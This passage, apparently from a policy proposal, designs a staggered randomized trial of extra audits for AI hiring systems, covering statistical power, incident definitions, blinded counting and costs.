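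| Group | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 220 employers | No extra audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit |
| B, 220 employers | No extra audit | No extra audit | Yearly audit | Yearly audit |
| C, 220 employers | No extra audit | No extra audit | No extra audit | Yearly audit |
| D, 220 employers | No extra audit | No extra audit | No extra audit | No extra audit; audits start in 2032 |

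The first year provides a baseline. In each later year, the researchers can compare audited and unaudited systems under the same economic conditions and with the same generation of language models. All employers would continue any checks the law requires, such as New York's bias audit, so the trial would measure the effect of additional audits.

From 2029 to 2031, the trial would cover 1,320 system-years with audits and 1,320 without. Because the groups are uneven in two of the three years, this would give about the same statistical precision as two equal groups of 1,100. Detecting a 30% reduction would take 735 system-years per group if incidents were independent, but employers that use the same product will tend to have incidents together. With ten employers per product and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, a standard correction multiplies the requirement by 1.45, to about 1,070.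 The trial would be just large enough to detect a 30% reduction and much too small to detect a 9% reduction, so failing to find an effect would not prove that audits are useless.

Everyone in the trial would need to use the same definition of an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations differ in how they define, classify, monitor and report AI incidents, which makes comparison difficult. One employer might record the parental-leave fault as a single incident and another as 120, one for each applicant. The trial could count each fault once and record how many people it affected.

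The auditors should not count the incidents, or better detection would again look like more harm. A separate team could examine the same number of randomly chosen decisions at every employer, whether audited or not, and handle complaints through the same form. As far as possible, its members should not know which employers have had an audit. The researchers should publish their choice of main outcome and method of analysis before the first results arrive, so that nobody can later pick the most flattering measure.

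The audits should include the features that seem to matter elsewhere: random assignment of auditors, fixed fees, repeat checks, and a retest after each fix. If each audit took 12 days at $1,000 a day, the 1,320 audits would cost about $16 million. That is a lot for a research project, but reasonable for a regulator considering making such audits compulsory for thousands of companies.

Finding 88 separate products may be the harder problem. If most employers buy from five vendors, adding more employers will not help much, because a fault in one product affects all its customers together. The regulator could include lending and medical triage systems, but then the definition of an incident would have to cover a refused loan and a missed heart attack as well as a lost interview. A smaller trial could instead use failure rates on standard tests as its main outcome. It might show within a year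 or two whether audits lead vendors to fix faults, but not how much harm those fixes prevent.
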